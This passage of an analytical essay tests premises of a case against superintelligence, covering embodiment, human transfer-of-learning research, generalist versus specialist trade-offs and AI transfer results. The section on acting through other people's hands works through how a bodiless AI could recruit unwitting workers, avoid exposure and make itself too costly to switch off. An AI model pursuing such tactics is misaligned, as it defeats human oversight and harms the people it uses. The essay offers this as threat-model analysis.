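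Brooks expects the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as do the people who predict success in two years. He also raises a safety problem with walking robots. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass increases eightfold, and by his reckoning so does the energy it needs to keep its balance. A full-sized robot can therefore hurt someone badly if it falls, and he advises people to stay at least 3 metres away.

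Progress has been faster in physical tasks that don't require handling objects. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and Narayanan wrote for AI as Normal Technology in 2026 that such cars are already much safer than human drivers. A self-driving car moves through a complicated physical environment, but it relies mostly on vision and avoids contact. This suggests that the remaining difficulty is more about contact and force than about having a body in general.

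### Intelligence without a body

In 1990 Brooks argued that an intelligent system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors, and he dismissed typed input and output as useless for the purpose. Language models are a strong counterexample. Brooks acknowledged in 2025 that they had become good at language and at answering general questions with no direct experience of anything except language, although everyone had expected them to need some grounding in the real world. He also said that they still make things up. And they learned from text written by people with bodies, so they still depend on human experience of the world.

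Oren Etzioni objected to Brooks on other grounds in the 1990s. In *Intelligence without Robots*, he argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments, because operating systems and databases are real environments too. A program that deletes the wrong file produces an unexpected result, much as a robot does when it bumps into a table. Software experiments are also cheaper and require less expertise. If Etzioni is right, intelligence may well require an environment that responds to the agent's actions, as Chollet says, but that environment need not be physical.

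A mind that had only worked with files would presumably be clumsy in a kitchen. The evidence is consistent with a mind needing a body for physical skills but not for many others, including programming and mathematics. This refutes the general claim that a mind needs a body to become intelligent.

### Acting through other people's hands

An intelligent program with no body could still affect the physical world. With access to the right accounts, it could send messages, move money, write software and operate existing machines. It could also pay or persuade people to do physical work. Human leaders already work mostly this way. A general does not have to be stronger than his soldiers, and the head of a shipping company does not have to know how to sail.

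The machines it used would not need human hands either. Brooks describes how packaging and suction grippers developed together, as shippers adopted soft packages that suction cups can pick up quickly. Changing the environment to suit a machine, as the shippers did, is often easier than building a machine to suit the environment.

But an AI that acts through people would depend on them, and they can refuse, make mistakes, report it or cut off its electricity. According to Brooks, even the robotaxis on the road in 2025 had people watching them remotely and occasionally sending them instructions. An AI that acts through people also has to wait for them, so thinking fast isn't enough for it to act fast.

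An AI's dependence on people limits its power more when it needs particular people than when it can replace them. Suppose a scheme requires 200 people who all know what it is for, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the scheme would probably be exposed. Now suppose it requires one person to do an ordinary-looking job, and the AI can ask ten people who each have an independent 50% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%, so individual refusals hardly matter. Most paid work is closer to the second case, because people rarely know everything their employer intends.

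Dependence can also be mutual. If a company has handed its accounts, software and orders to an AI, its managers may find switching it off so expensive that their formal power to do so gives them little control. Lacking hands would not by itself prevent an AI from reaching that position, though lacking some important skills might.

The argument from dependence is much stronger against an AI that tries to do without people. Its computers need power stations, spare parts and chip factories, and people now do most of the skilled manual work these require. If Brooks is right about dexterity, an AI that got rid of people in the next few years would soon stop working. This gives it a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to let them decide what happens. Slave owners depended on the labour of the people they enslaved and still had power over them.

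## Does human expertise carry over from one field to another?

When learning carries over from one task to another, psychologists call it "transfer". Near transfer is between similar tasks, such as analytic geometry and calculus, and far transfer is between tasks with little in common, such as Latin grammar and calculus. Premise 5 of the case against superintelligence is that learning carries over only weakly from field to field, in both people and AI systems. The evidence on people goes back more than a century and mostly supports this premise.

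### Areas and letters

Around 1900, schools claimed that their exercises improved pupils' general abilities of attention and accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this claim in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). Six people estimated the areas of paper shapes, then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after every guess. They then estimated the original shapes again. Their average error fell from about 14 square centimetres to about 7 on rectangles like those they had practised on, but only from about 18 to 14 on triangles, circles and irregular shapes of similar size.

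One person accounted for all of the improvement on the other shapes. The remaining five did no better on average than before, and two of them did worse. That one person tended to guess too low and had learned to correct for it, which helps with any shape. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task probably improves another only where the two share "identical elements", such as this correction.

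In another experiment, five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both e and s. They improved considerably, but lost much of the gain when they had to look for other pairs of letters. Eight people with no practice also took 5 to 14% less time on a second attempt, so part of any improvement came from repeating the test. One person practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes and cut their time by 30%. On other parts of speech, their time fell only from about 43 minutes to 41, and their errors rose from 15 to 50. Thorndike and Woodworth called these experiments "rough", and so few people took part that the results could show only a general tendency.

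### What chess masters remember

If practice carries over only to tasks that share elements with it, how far expertise carries over depends on what the expert has learned. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered about as many moves as weaker players did. But only the masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated this test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They also used boards with randomly placed pieces. The table shows roughly how many pieces each player put on the right square after one five-second look.

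| Position | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real middle game, 24–26 pieces | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Real endgame, 12–15 pieces | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random middle game | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The master's advantage disappeared on the random boards, so he did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon explained this by "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that a player recognises as one unit. People can hold only about five items in short-term memory, so a master who remembers 20 or more pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five. A castled king with its rook and three pawns, for example, might be one item to a master and five to a beginner. The players' timing fitted this explanation, because they tended to put down several related pieces quickly and then pause for two seconds or more before the next group. By the usual estimate, a master knows about 50,000 chunks.

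The 1973 study tested only three players, too few to establish that skill makes no difference on random boards. Skill does make a small difference. Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, and the strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest in all of them except the 1973 study. Players rated 400 Elo points higher, a gap at which the stronger player can expect to win about 91% of the game points against the weaker, recalled about one more piece from a random board and five more from a real one.

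This small advantage also seems to come from chunks, because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance even when the pieces are shuffled. A computer program that had learned chunks from real games showed the same effect. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the advantage in other fields too, such as music and computer programming. Experts recalled shuffled material from their own field better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for missing studies. However, in a Soviet study from 1927 that Gobet and Simon describe, chess masters did better than other people on memory tests only when the material was related to chess.

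### A memory for digits

Most people can repeat about seven random digits after hearing them once. Steve Faloon raised his limit from 7 to 79 digits with more than 230 hours of practice, as he, Anders Ericsson and William Chase reported in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980). In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, Ericsson describes Faloon as about as typical an undergraduate as the researchers could have hoped to find.

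Faloon was a keen runner, and he turned groups of digits into running times. He could store 3526 as 3 minutes 52.6 seconds for a mile, which gave him one meaningful item to remember instead of four separate digits. When the researchers switched him to letters after three months of practice, he could repeat only about six, because he couldn't turn letters into running times.

In a later report, Chase and Ericsson argued that experts in general get around the limits of short-term memory by using knowledge they have already stored. Their examples are telegraph operators who could lag 15 to 20 words behind an incoming Morse message, and people who do complicated arithmetic in their heads. These mental calculators can usually repeat two or three times as many digits as other people without having practised this, which is near transfer because both tasks use numbers.

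### Brain training

Faloon trained one narrow skill. Many commercial and school programmes aim to improve thinking generally, either by strengthening working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time) or by exercising the mind through chess, music or video games. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of earlier meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. These covered 332 samples and 21,968 people.

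The table gives the average benefit of training in standard deviations. On a scale like IQ's, where one standard deviation is 15 points, a benefit of 0.30 would be 4.5 points. The near-transfer column gives the effect of working-memory training on other memory tasks. The far-transfer column gives the effect of all the programmes on abilities such as reasoning, language and speed.

| Studies and corrections | Near transfer | Far transfer |
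|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.00 |

An active control group does some other demanding activity while the other group trains. Without one, the trained group may do better just because its members expect to improve. For music training, the far-transfer effect was 0.19 across all studies but 0.03 in those with active controls.

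Publication bias arises because researchers are less likely to publish small studies with disappointing results. It is a serious problem here because the typical study had only about 20 people per group. A study of that size can reliably detect only very large effects of about 0.8 or 0.9. Detecting an effect of 0.30 would take about 175 people per group. In one of their corrections, Sala and colleagues checked whether less precise studies reported larger effects, and estimated what a perfectly precise study would find.

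The figure is exactly zero partly because, when the correction found no clear sign of an effect, they generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero. But the uncorrected figure with active controls was already only 0.04, or about half an IQ point. The evidence on chess is thinner than the rest, with nine samples, only three of which had active controls. There are many more studies of working memory. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019), a separate analysis of one commercial programme, also found far-transfer effects near zero across 50 studies, though it comes from the same research group.

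Sala and colleagues conclude that the lack of far transfer is a constant feature of human cognition. The evidence from short training programmes is strong. The researchers doubt that even the near-transfer effects reflect better memory, since people may just have learned how to do that type of test.

### Learning speed is not transfer

These results don't rule out a general ability. People could differ in how fast they learn any field even if no training programme changes that speed, just as adults differ in height even though exercises don't make them taller.

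A person can have a large general advantage in learning even if no expertise carries over from one field to another. Suppose that mastering a field takes 50,000 patterns, the usual estimate for chess. An ordinary learner who acquires five patterns an hour needs 10,000 hours, while someone who acquires ten an hour needs 5,000. If both then take up medicine, and nothing they learned from chess helps them, the faster learner will again need half the time.

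Sala and colleagues give much the same explanation for people who excel in several fields. Fernand Gobet's view seems to have shifted. In 1996 he and Simon reported that the few studies of the question had found no link between chess skill and general ability. But the 2019 analysis, which he co-wrote, cites later work on chess as evidence that abler people learn faster. The general factor in mental tests fits the later view, although it doesn't establish what causes the differences between people.

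Thorndike and Woodworth had already noticed another gap in the evidence from their experiments, which measured how well people did a second task but not how quickly they could improve at it. They allowed that training might help someone acquire a new ability faster even if it didn't give them that ability.

So premise 5 can be true of people without contradicting those who believe in general intelligence, because it concerns skills someone has already learned, while their argument relies mainly on the ability to learn new ones. The research does count against the idea that a mind can make itself generally cleverer just by practising something difficult.

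### What schooling adds

School lasts much longer than a brain-training programme and covers more subjects. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by 1 to 5 points. They used three kinds of study to separate the effect of school from the tendency of cleverer people to stay there longer:

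- Studies that allowed for people's earlier test scores found a gain of about 1 point a year.
- Studies of laws that made pupils stay at school longer found about 2 points.
- Studies of children born just before or after the cut-off date for starting school found about 5 points.

Even the lowest of these is larger than the far-transfer effect of brain training with active controls. It isn't clear whether the gains from successive years of school add up, or whether school improves thinking in general. An earlier study by Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary, which followed people from age 11 to old age, found that education was linked to better scores on particular tests rather than to a higher general factor. The gains may therefore come from separate skills that happen to help on intelligence tests.

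A collection of separate skills can still be very useful if those skills are needed in many fields. Someone who learned to read from novels, for example, can read a chemistry textbook, although the novels taught her no chemistry. This fits the theory of identical elements, because both books contain written words. Literacy is useful in so many fields because people have written down so much of their knowledge.

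Mathematics is similar. Anything that grows by 7% per period doubles in about ten periods, whether it is money growing by 7% a year or a bacterial colony growing by 7% a minute. A person who has learned this rule in finance can use it in biology, but she still has to learn from biology when it stops applying, such as when the colony runs out of food and stops growing.

The scientific method also contains tools of this kind. The active control group in brain-training research serves the same purpose as the placebo in a drug trial, and the same reasoning applies to tests of fertilisers and teaching methods. None of this contradicts the findings of Sala and colleagues, who tested whether training improves unrelated abilities. But it weakens their advice that schools should concentrate on knowledge specific to each field, unless that knowledge includes tools that many fields share.

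### Practice without a human lifespan

People specialise partly because their lives are short. Someone who practised for 2,000 hours a year over a 40-year career would accumulate 80,000 hours, enough for eight fields at 10,000 hours each. Few people have that much time to practise, and every new chess master has to learn the patterns because nobody can copy them from another master's brain.

Software doesn't have these limits. If 1,000 copies of a program practise at once, and its developers can combine what the copies learn, the program gets 10,000 hours of practice in ten hours. The developers can then give the skill to any number of further copies. An AI could therefore become expert in hundreds of fields without far transfer. Developers can also redesign the learner itself, whereas human training has to work with the brain a person already has.

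Parallel practice helps most when feedback is fast and each attempt takes few resources. A thousand copies of an AI can play a thousand games of chess at the same time, but finding out how patients are doing five years after an operation takes five years, however many copies there are. Some situations, such as a war between nuclear powers, have hardly any past cases to learn from, though people have little practice with them either.

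An AI may also need to learn field-specific patterns. If expertise in medicine or diplomacy depends on tens of thousands of them, a very intelligent AI new to the field would have to learn them before it could match the experts. It might learn them quickly, but a high score in mathematics would not be a substitute for knowing them.

On the other hand, people may depend heavily on patterns because their short-term memory is small. A computer can store every piece on a random board exactly, and a chess program can examine millions of positions, while a master considers a few dozen moves at most. Calculation can therefore replace some of the patterns a human expert needs. This works well in chess, where the rules are exact and a program can check the consequences of each move, but it is much harder in diplomacy, where nobody can write down the rules.

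## Does breadth cost performance?

The sixth premise of the case against superintelligence is that breadth reduces performance, so a system built for everything does worse in each field than a specialist. The argument is that time, energy and memory used for one task aren't available for another, so a mind that divides them among a hundred tasks should do each one worse than a mind that does only that task. Bono, Draghi and Turner (2020), in *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion*, compare the generalist to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but may open a can less well than a can opener.

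### Specialists and generalists in nature

Biologists have long wondered why generalists don't displace specialists. Most plant-eating insects eat only one kind of plant or a few related ones, even though an insect that can eat many kinds has more food available. The classic explanation is a genetic trade-off, in which gene variants that help an insect on one plant harm it on another.

Goldfeder and colleagues use this explanation to argue for specialised AI. They cite Forister, Dyer and colleagues (2012), *Revisiting the evolution of ecological specialization, with emphasis on insect–plant interactions*, for the claim that a generalist has traits suited to many environments but never the best combination for any one. That paper describes this as an assumption in older models and reports that experiments have rarely found the trade-off. In a typical experiment, biologists raise insect siblings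 from several families on two kinds of plant. If there were a trade-off, the families that did best on one plant would tend to do worst on the other, but the correlation between performance on the two plants is nearly always positive or indistinguishable from zero. Some families are more vigorous on both plants, much as some people do better on most mental tests.

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite a 1988 review by Douglas Futuyma and Gabriel Moreno for the claim that organisms face persistent trade-offs. According to Forister and colleagues, that review already suggested that genetic trade-offs might be uncommon. The failure to find them isn't conclusive, because most of the experiments used weak designs and measured only young insects. A few genes could also reduce a generalist's performance without showing up in comparisons between families.

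Experiments with microbes let researchers observe evolution directly. In *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023) grew 448 lineages of brewer's yeast for 50 days, about 500 generations. Some lineages lived with a constant level of salt or copper, or with neither, and others were switched between two levels every day. Yeast that adapted to high salt became worse at growing without salt, and vice versa. Adapting to copper involved no such tradeoff. Most lineages in the changing environments gained breadth but lost some peak performance, though a few became generalists that outperformed the specialists in the specialists' own environment.

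Other experiments have found that breadth clearly reduces performance. In *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, Legros and Koella (2010) let a parasite evolve for 13 generations on either one of four mosquito lines or all four. The specialists infected their own line best and the other lines worst, while the generalists were intermediate on every line.

A specialist may also be narrow without having gained anything from it. In one experiment, bacteria lived on glucose alone for 50,000 generations, and their ability to use other foods declined. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) recounts that separate populations lost similar abilities early on, which suggested a trade-off. But *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (Leiby and Marx, 2014) found that most of the specialisation came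 from neutral mutations. The bacteria no longer needed the ability to use other foods, so natural selection did not remove the mutations that damaged it.

It helps to reconcile these results if we think of a frontier, where a gain in one ability means a loss in another. Visher and Boots (2020), in *The problem of mediocre generalists*, call it a Pareto front. Suppose the front for two foods includes the scores 100 and 40, 80 and 80, and 40 and 100. An organism that scores 50 on both can improve on both until it reaches 80 and 80, where it first faces a trade-off. Visher and Boots cite an experiment in which generalists adapted as fast as specialists at first but fell behind over a longer period. No one knows where the front lies for AI systems, but they have improved on many tests at once, which suggests that they have not reached it.

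Breadth could also slow adaptation. If a mutation gives a 10% advantage in one of five equally common environments and does nothing in the others, its average advantage is 2%, so it spreads more slowly in a generalist population than in one that specializes in that environment. Bono and colleagues call this a cost in evolvability. Their main evidence comes from a virus that infects bacteria. Many of the mutations that let it infect new hosts made it grow less well on its usual host, but some were harmless or even helpful there. When both hosts were present, specialists still adapted faster to the usual one. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the full hypothesis.

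### People as generalist specialists

How much breadth reduces performance may depend on brain size. Forister and colleagues report that specialist insects choose food plants faster than generalists do, and choose better places to lay their eggs. One explanation is that a small nervous system can't attend to many kinds of cue. If so, specialising should help most in animals that can process the least information.

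People have much larger brains and live almost everywhere. Roberts and Stewart (2018), in *Defining the ‘generalist specialist’ niche for Pleistocene Homo sapiens*, argue that our species is a "generalist specialist", meaning that it spread into very different environments and some of its populations then specialised in extreme ones. The Max Planck Society's *Homo sapiens' secret of success* (2018) gives as examples mammoth hunters in the Arctic and foragers in mountain rainforests. Earlier human species such as *Homo erectus*, by contrast, seem to have kept mostly to mixtures of forest and grassland.

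Evidence that another human species lived in such extremes could refute Roberts and Stewart's hypothesis. If it is right, breadth and specialisation can coexist at different levels. A mammoth hunter might have starved in a rainforest, but a child born to mammoth hunters could presumably have learned to live there if rainforest foragers had raised it. In this case a general ability to learn produces the specialists, whereas the premise assumes that generalists and specialists compete.

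### The case for specialised AI

Goldfeder and colleagues give several reasons to expect specialised AI to win. One is that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This argument counts only against universal intelligence, and it assumes that specialised and general systems have equal resources. Suppose one company spends $10 million on a system for a single field, and another spends $5 billion on a system for 100 fields. The second company spends an average of $50 million per field, five times as much as the first, before counting any benefit from applying what it learns in one field to another.

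Another reason is interference between tasks, or "negative transfer". A neural network learns by adjusting many internal settings called parameters, and two tasks may require opposite adjustments. For example, a model might have only one parameter, which works best at 2 for task A and at 6 for task B. If the error on each task is the squared distance from its best value, the best single value for both is 4, which gives an error of 4 on each task. Two separate models could avoid this error, and so could one model with a second parameter and a way to identify the task.

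Many large models use a similar solution, called a "mixture of experts". A small part of the network, the router, sends each piece of text to only a few specialised parts. For example, Nemotron-3-Ultra, an open model from the chip maker NVIDIA, has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion at a time. The router learns during training which parts to use, so no one has to assign the parts to subjects.

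Goldfeder and colleagues regard routing as an admission that generality has limits. They may be right about how such models work, but a model with specialised parts is still one system with many abilities. They concede this when they write that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would lose to a protein-folding specialist unless it recovered specialisation internally. They say the same AI should not do both jobs, which is sensible engineering advice but doesn't prevent one AI from having both abilities. Its internal arrangement makes little difference to the question of how powerful it could be.

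### Contests between specialists and generalists

Goldfeder and colleagues' best example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, it predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Its designers built the network for this problem and trained it on structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Ordinary text gives a language model very little training in predicting protein shapes.

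But AlphaFold's history also includes a case where a broader system did better than narrower ones. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, as well as proteins. DeepMind reported that it beat tools designed only to predict how drugs attach to proteins. The same physics governs all these molecules, so a broader system could learn that physics from more examples.

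Specialists have a clearer advantage in chess. Stockfish, a free chess program that runs on an ordinary laptop, plays far better than any person, while leading language models in 2025 still lost track of the pieces and sometimes attempted illegal moves. Calculation works so well in chess that general knowledge of the world adds little.

Programming contests have produced the most detailed comparisons. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI adapted its general model o1 for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. OpenAI trained the model further on programming and built a procedure that generated 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike and chose up to 50 to submit. On Codeforces, a contest website, the extra training raised the model's rating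 from 1673 to 1807, and the selection procedure raised it to 2214. At the 2024 IOI, the adapted system scored 213 out of 600. Fifty solutions chosen at random would have scored about 156.

OpenAI's next model, o3, had no procedure of this kind. It reached a rating of 2724 on Codeforces and scored 395.64 on the same IOI problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The researchers generated about 1,000 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to generate. During training, o3 had also developed its own way of checking its work. It wrote a slow but simple program and compared that program's answers with those of the fast one.

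The comparison was uneven because o3 was newer and had more training. Specialisation clearly helped o1, but its advantage lasted only until the next general model arrived. This is a practical problem for anyone who builds specialised models while general models are improving quickly.

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a general model and specialised only the procedure for generating, grouping and ranking its solutions. With this procedure, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) problems.

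A more specialised system did better still. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained NVIDIA's models on 22,000 contest problems. Their system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 IOI problems, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The system had the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the contestants, but the organisers did not supervise the run, and it used up to 760 specialised processors.

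However, the specialist depended on general models, which wrote the worked solutions it trained on. The table gives the average score for a single attempt on the 2025 problems, without the search procedure that produced the contest result.

| Model | Extra training for contests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | none | 21.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | DeepSeek's solutions, then practice with automatic grading | 48.5% |
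| Nemotron-3-Ultra | none | 45.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | DeepSeek's solutions | 50.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | GLM-5.2's solutions | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | none | 66.0% |

Specialisation improved both NVIDIA models, but on a single attempt neither matched GLM-5.2, a stronger general model. Ficek and colleagues did not enter GLM-5.2 in the 2026 contest with the same search procedure, so we can't tell from the specialist's win over the human contestants whether it would also have beaten GLM-5.2.

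General models have also overtaken specialists in other fields. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general Gemini model read the problems in English and won gold with 35 points, within the contestants' time limit. DeepMind had given this version extra training in mathematics, so it was partly specialised.

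Google's Med-PaLM 2, which was tuned for medicine, answered 86.5% of a set of medical exam questions correctly in 2023. Later that year, Microsoft researchers reached 90.2% with OpenAI's general model GPT-4, using carefully designed prompts instead of further training. GPT-4 also beat BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg had trained largely on financial text, on several financial tasks. These comparisons are old, and answering exam questions is not the same as treating patients, but the results suggest that specialising a weaker model often gains less than starting with a stronger one.

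### What decides the outcome

Sharing one model between tasks can also improve performance, depending on how similar the tasks are and how much data each has. Suppose the one-parameter model now has to estimate the best value for each task from noisy examples. The estimate for one task has an average squared error of 1 with little data and 0.01 with plenty. A shared model averages the two estimates, which halves the error from noise but adds error if the tasks have different best values. The table gives the average error per task.

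| Best values for the two tasks | Data per task | Separate models | One shared value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2.5 | little | 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 and 2.5 | plenty | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 2 and 6 | little | 1 | 4.5 |
| 2 and 6 | plenty | 0.01 | 4.0 |

The shared model does better only when the tasks are similar and data is scarce. This fits some of the contests, such as chess, where programs can generate as many practice games as they need and so have little to gain from data about anything else. A field with only a few hundred recorded cases might gain a lot from data about related fields.

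A large enough model can avoid most of the compromise by learning shared features for both tasks and separate corrections for each, as a doctor learns anatomy once and then the details of each disease. So interference is worst in small models, and developers who can afford larger ones have less need to choose between breadth and performance.

Larger models cost more to run, which gives small specialists a lasting commercial advantage. The smaller NVIDIA model in the programming table scored 48.5% after its contest training, slightly above the untuned larger model's 45.5%, while using 3 billion parameters at a time instead of 55 billion. A company that answers the same kind of question a million times a day has a strong reason to prefer the small specialist. The saving matters much less for a one-time decision worth millions of dollars.

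Breadth probably reduces performance when the specialist and the generalist have the same budget, the specialist has plenty of data, and knowledge from other fields would help it little. This is not true of AI systems in general, because their budgets are rarely equal and many fields overlap.

### Generalists that use specialists

A generalist also doesn't need to match a specialist if it can use one. A language model that plays chess badly can run Stockfish and play its moves. An AI that can't predict a protein's shape can look it up in AlphaFold's free database, which covers more than 200 million proteins.

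A general model can also make specialist tools. The simple checking programs that o3 wrote were tools for a single problem. In the 2026 contest, NVIDIA's model wrote some programs to generate test cases and others to score its candidate solutions. Training a new specialist takes more data and computing power, but general models did a large part of that work for the NVIDIA specialists by writing solutions used to train them. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend combining specialists into larger systems where necessary. They want engineers to design the coordination, but a capable general model could do some of it.

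A generalist that relies on specialists still has to recognise when it needs one and notice when the specialist's answer is wrong. The best specialist may belong to a rival who keeps it secret, and fields with few recorded cases may have no specialist and too little data to train one. People can use Stockfish and AlphaFold too, so these tools remove some of an AI's weaknesses without putting it ahead of people. To gain an advantage, it would need better tools than people have, or to use the same tools faster or more skilfully.

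## Can AI systems carry what they learn to new problems?

Premise 5 covers AI systems as well as people. The main reply is that weak transfer matters little if the same learner can master one field after another.

Yudkowsky has treated intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation since 2008, when he wrote *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* and other essays. This means steering events, in many fields and with few resources, towards outcomes that would be very unlikely by chance. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither can build what the other does. A person can learn to build both by watching the animals, although people have no instinct for building dams or hives.

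An AI could be general in three different ways, which are easy to confuse:

- Broad training: developers train one model on nearly everything, so it already has skills in many fields.
- A general method: developers can apply one way of training to many fields, but they may get a separate system each time.
- Learning in use: a finished model quickly picks up new things while it works, without further training.

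### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, used DeepMind's Go program against the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to advance through accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised components from many companies, so no single laboratory would get far ahead. AlphaGo Zero needed very little of either. Its designers gave it the rules of Go but no human games and no hints about good play. It has one neural network, which looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and who will win. It learns in a cycle:

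1. A search uses the network's estimates to explore how the game might continue, and finds better moves than the network would alone.
2. The program plays whole games against itself in this way.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the search's choices and the actual results.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches.

Within three days, AlphaGo Zero was far stronger at Go than any person. Yudkowsky concluded that centuries of human knowledge about Go had been no barrier, and he expects the same of other fields. In his reply for MIRI, he imagined an "AGI Zero" that would surpass people at reasoning and scientific investigation in the same way. He argued that human civilisation also taught itself, since no aliens gave us lessons.

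He concedes that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. This is a large concession, because the program needed far more practice than a person gets. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days, more than 30 times the 146,000 that someone would play at ten games a day for 40 years. It could play that many because Go gives fast and exact feedback, which many other fields do not. Yudkowsky foresaw that sceptics would fall back on this point, and asked them to state it explicitly as an assumption that later evidence could test.

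Later in 2017, DeepMind applied a more general version of the program, AlphaZero, to chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. It beat a leading program in each. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random settings, so the shogi network used nothing the chess network had learned, although the two games are related. MuZero, a successor from 2019, did not need the rules for its search, but DeepMind still trained it separately on each game. These programs are strong evidence that the training method is general, but they provide no evidence that knowledge transfers between fields.

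Language models are closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. In a later comment on his essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because a simple standard design with a great deal of computing power had beaten many specialised programs without extra training for each task. Unlike AlphaZero, each of these models was a single network with many skills.

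### Training in one field, testing in others

A language model's many skills could come from applying what it learned in one field to others, or just from seeing examples of every field in its training data. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by training a model in one field and testing it in others.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other fields. They evaluated more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had failed to carry their gains over. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions written by another model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and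 training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to a correct answer.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over well to other fields, while imitation often made models worse at things they could do before. Huan and colleagues looked inside the models for the reason and found that imitation had changed their internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning had. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens things a model already does some of the time, whereas imitation pushes it towards someone else's way of writing.

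Part of this apparent transfer may therefore be the model retaining skills it already had. Some of it may also come from habits, such as checking each step, that are useful in programming and science too. That would fit Thorndike and Woodworth's theory that practice at one task helps with another when the two share elements. The controlled experiment used one fairly small model, so it doesn't show how much the largest models transfer. But it does show that the amount of transfer depends on how developers train a model, which is a reason to doubt that weak transfer is a permanent feature of AI.

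In July 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, compared the time horizons of AI models across fields. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best models had horizons of roughly one to several hours on programming, mathematics and science tasks. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Yet horizons were growing at similar rates in both groups of tasks.

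If horizons in both groups double every four months, a field whose horizons are 100 times shorter is about 27 months behind. The horizons METR measured in 2025 are now far out of date, and its comparison doesn't separate transfer from training in each field. But the comparison does suggest that broadly trained models can improve in many fields at once, even if their abilities are very uneven.

### Games without instructions

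Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns rather than how much it knows. ARC Prize, a foundation he co-founded, runs them. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with each pair showing a grid before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, every blue square drops until it lands on a grey bar, or turns red if it reaches the bottom. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so memorising more facts should not help much.

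ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead. Human designers made each game by hand, and the player gets no instructions, rules or stated goal (ARC Prize, 2026). One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to find out what each action does, what counts as winning and how the guards behave, then use this knowledge on harder levels. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles.

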